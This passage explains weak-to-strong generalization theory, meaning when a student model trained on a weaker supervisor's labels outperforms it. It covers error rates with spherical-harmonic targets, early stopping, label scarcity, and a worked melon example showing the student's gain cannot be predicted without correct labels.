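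Oliveira and Paquette show that the student reaches the quadratic limit, up to a constant factor, when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the target is a single spherical harmonic. Spherical harmonics are like pure tones for functions on a sphere, with degree corresponding to pitch. If there are d input features, the target has degree k and the supervisor has d^α neurons, with α > k, then the supervisor's error is of order d^(−(α − k)) and the student's is of order d^(−2(α − k)). For example, with 100 features, a target of degree 1 and 1,000 neurons, the supervisor's error is 10% and the student's is 1%, ignoring constants. The result assumes, without proof, that their formulas accurately describe real networks of this type, though their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

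The student reaches the limit only if training stops at the right time, which depends on the degree of the target. Learning a pattern of degree k takes time of order d^(k+1), where d is the number of features, so with 100 features, a pattern of degree 2 takes about a hundred times as long as one of degree 1. If the target contains patterns of several degrees, one stopping time may not suit them all, and the improvement can then be smaller than quadratic.

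Without the assumption about the target, the two-target argument applies again. The target could have been the supervisor's own output, including the spurious remainder, and the labels would have been the same. The supervisor would then have no error, and stopping early would only make the student worse.

A shortage of labels can have a similar effect to stopping training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the student has the same features as its supervisor, uses the same training rule and always trains to the end. It can still beat the supervisor in linear regression, but only if the number of weak labels is in a certain range. With too few labels, it learns too little about the target, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. The range can also split into two intervals, depending on the noise and on how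 the inputs vary. If the student is wider than its supervisor, whichever is scarcer, labels or neurons, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. When neurons are scarcer, adding labels no longer does harm.

### Two targets in regression

The theorem by Charikar and colleagues guarantees a gain for every target in the student's class. Li and Cai show that the guarantee can fail when the target may lie outside the class. We can restate their example in terms of melons. Melons undergo three independent checks, for firmness, weight and stem, and half pass each one. Let F, W and S be +1 if a melon passes the respective check and −1 if it fails. The supervisor predicts a melon's sugar reading, relative to the average, as 2F + W + S. The student can represent any weighted sum of F and W but can't use S. It therefore learns 2F + W, and the misfit is the average of S²,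 which is 1.

Now consider two possible targets, F/2 + S and −F/2 − S. All the errors are average squared differences.

| | Target F/2 + S | Target −F/2 − S |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | 3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Error of a student trained on correct labels | 1 | 1 |

The melons, the supervisor's predictions and the trained student are identical in both columns. Trained on correct labels, the student would be far more accurate than the supervisor for either target, so it is the stronger model in the usual sense. Yet training on the supervisor's labels makes it worse than the supervisor for one of the targets. Li and Cai prove that any method that uses no correct labels to predict whether the student will gain or lose is wrong with probability at least 1/2 for one of the two targets, even with unlimited unlabeled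 data.

For a student like this one, which learns the closest rule in a class of weighted sums, the gain has an exact formula:

gain = the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent − the part of the target that the student can't represent,

where the size of each part is its average square. For the first target, the supervisor is right about S. The student filters out no error and loses S itself, so the gain is 0 − 1 = −1. For the second target, the supervisor is wrong about S by 2. The student filters out an error of 2² = 4 and again loses S, for a gain of 4 − 1 = 3.

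If we knew that the target was in the student's class, the second part would be zero, and the first would equal the misfit. The student's gain would then be exactly the misfit, which we can measure without any correct labels. If we know only that the part of the target outside the class has an average square of at most A, the gain can be anywhere between

misfit − 2√(A · misfit) and misfit + 2√(A · misfit).

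With A = 1 and a misfit of 1, the range is from −1 to 3, so the two targets in the example are the extremes. The student is certain to gain if A is less than a quarter of the misfit, so the guarantee can hold even if the assumption that the target is in the class is slightly wrong. Relying on the guarantee then requires knowing how wrong the assumption is.

The gains in the original two-target argument add up to zero or less, while here they average 1, which equals the misfit. If both targets were equally likely, using the student would make sense. But treating them as equally likely is a judgment about which targets are plausible, and the supervisor's predictions can't confirm it.

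Adding a second supervisor doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it predicts −2F + W − S, so that its student gains 3 for the first target and loses 1 for the second. The packing house could train a single student on a weighted average of the two supervisors' predictions. The best weight for the first supervisor is 5/8 for the first target and 3/8 for the second. Without correct labels, any method of choosing the weights gives an expected squared error at least 0.25 above the best possible for one of the two targets.

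As in classification, a correct label can distinguish the two targets. Under the first, a melon is sweeter than average exactly when it passes the stem check, and under the second, exactly when it fails. One accurate sugar reading is therefore enough. If the readings are noisy, the number needed grows with the variance of the noise.
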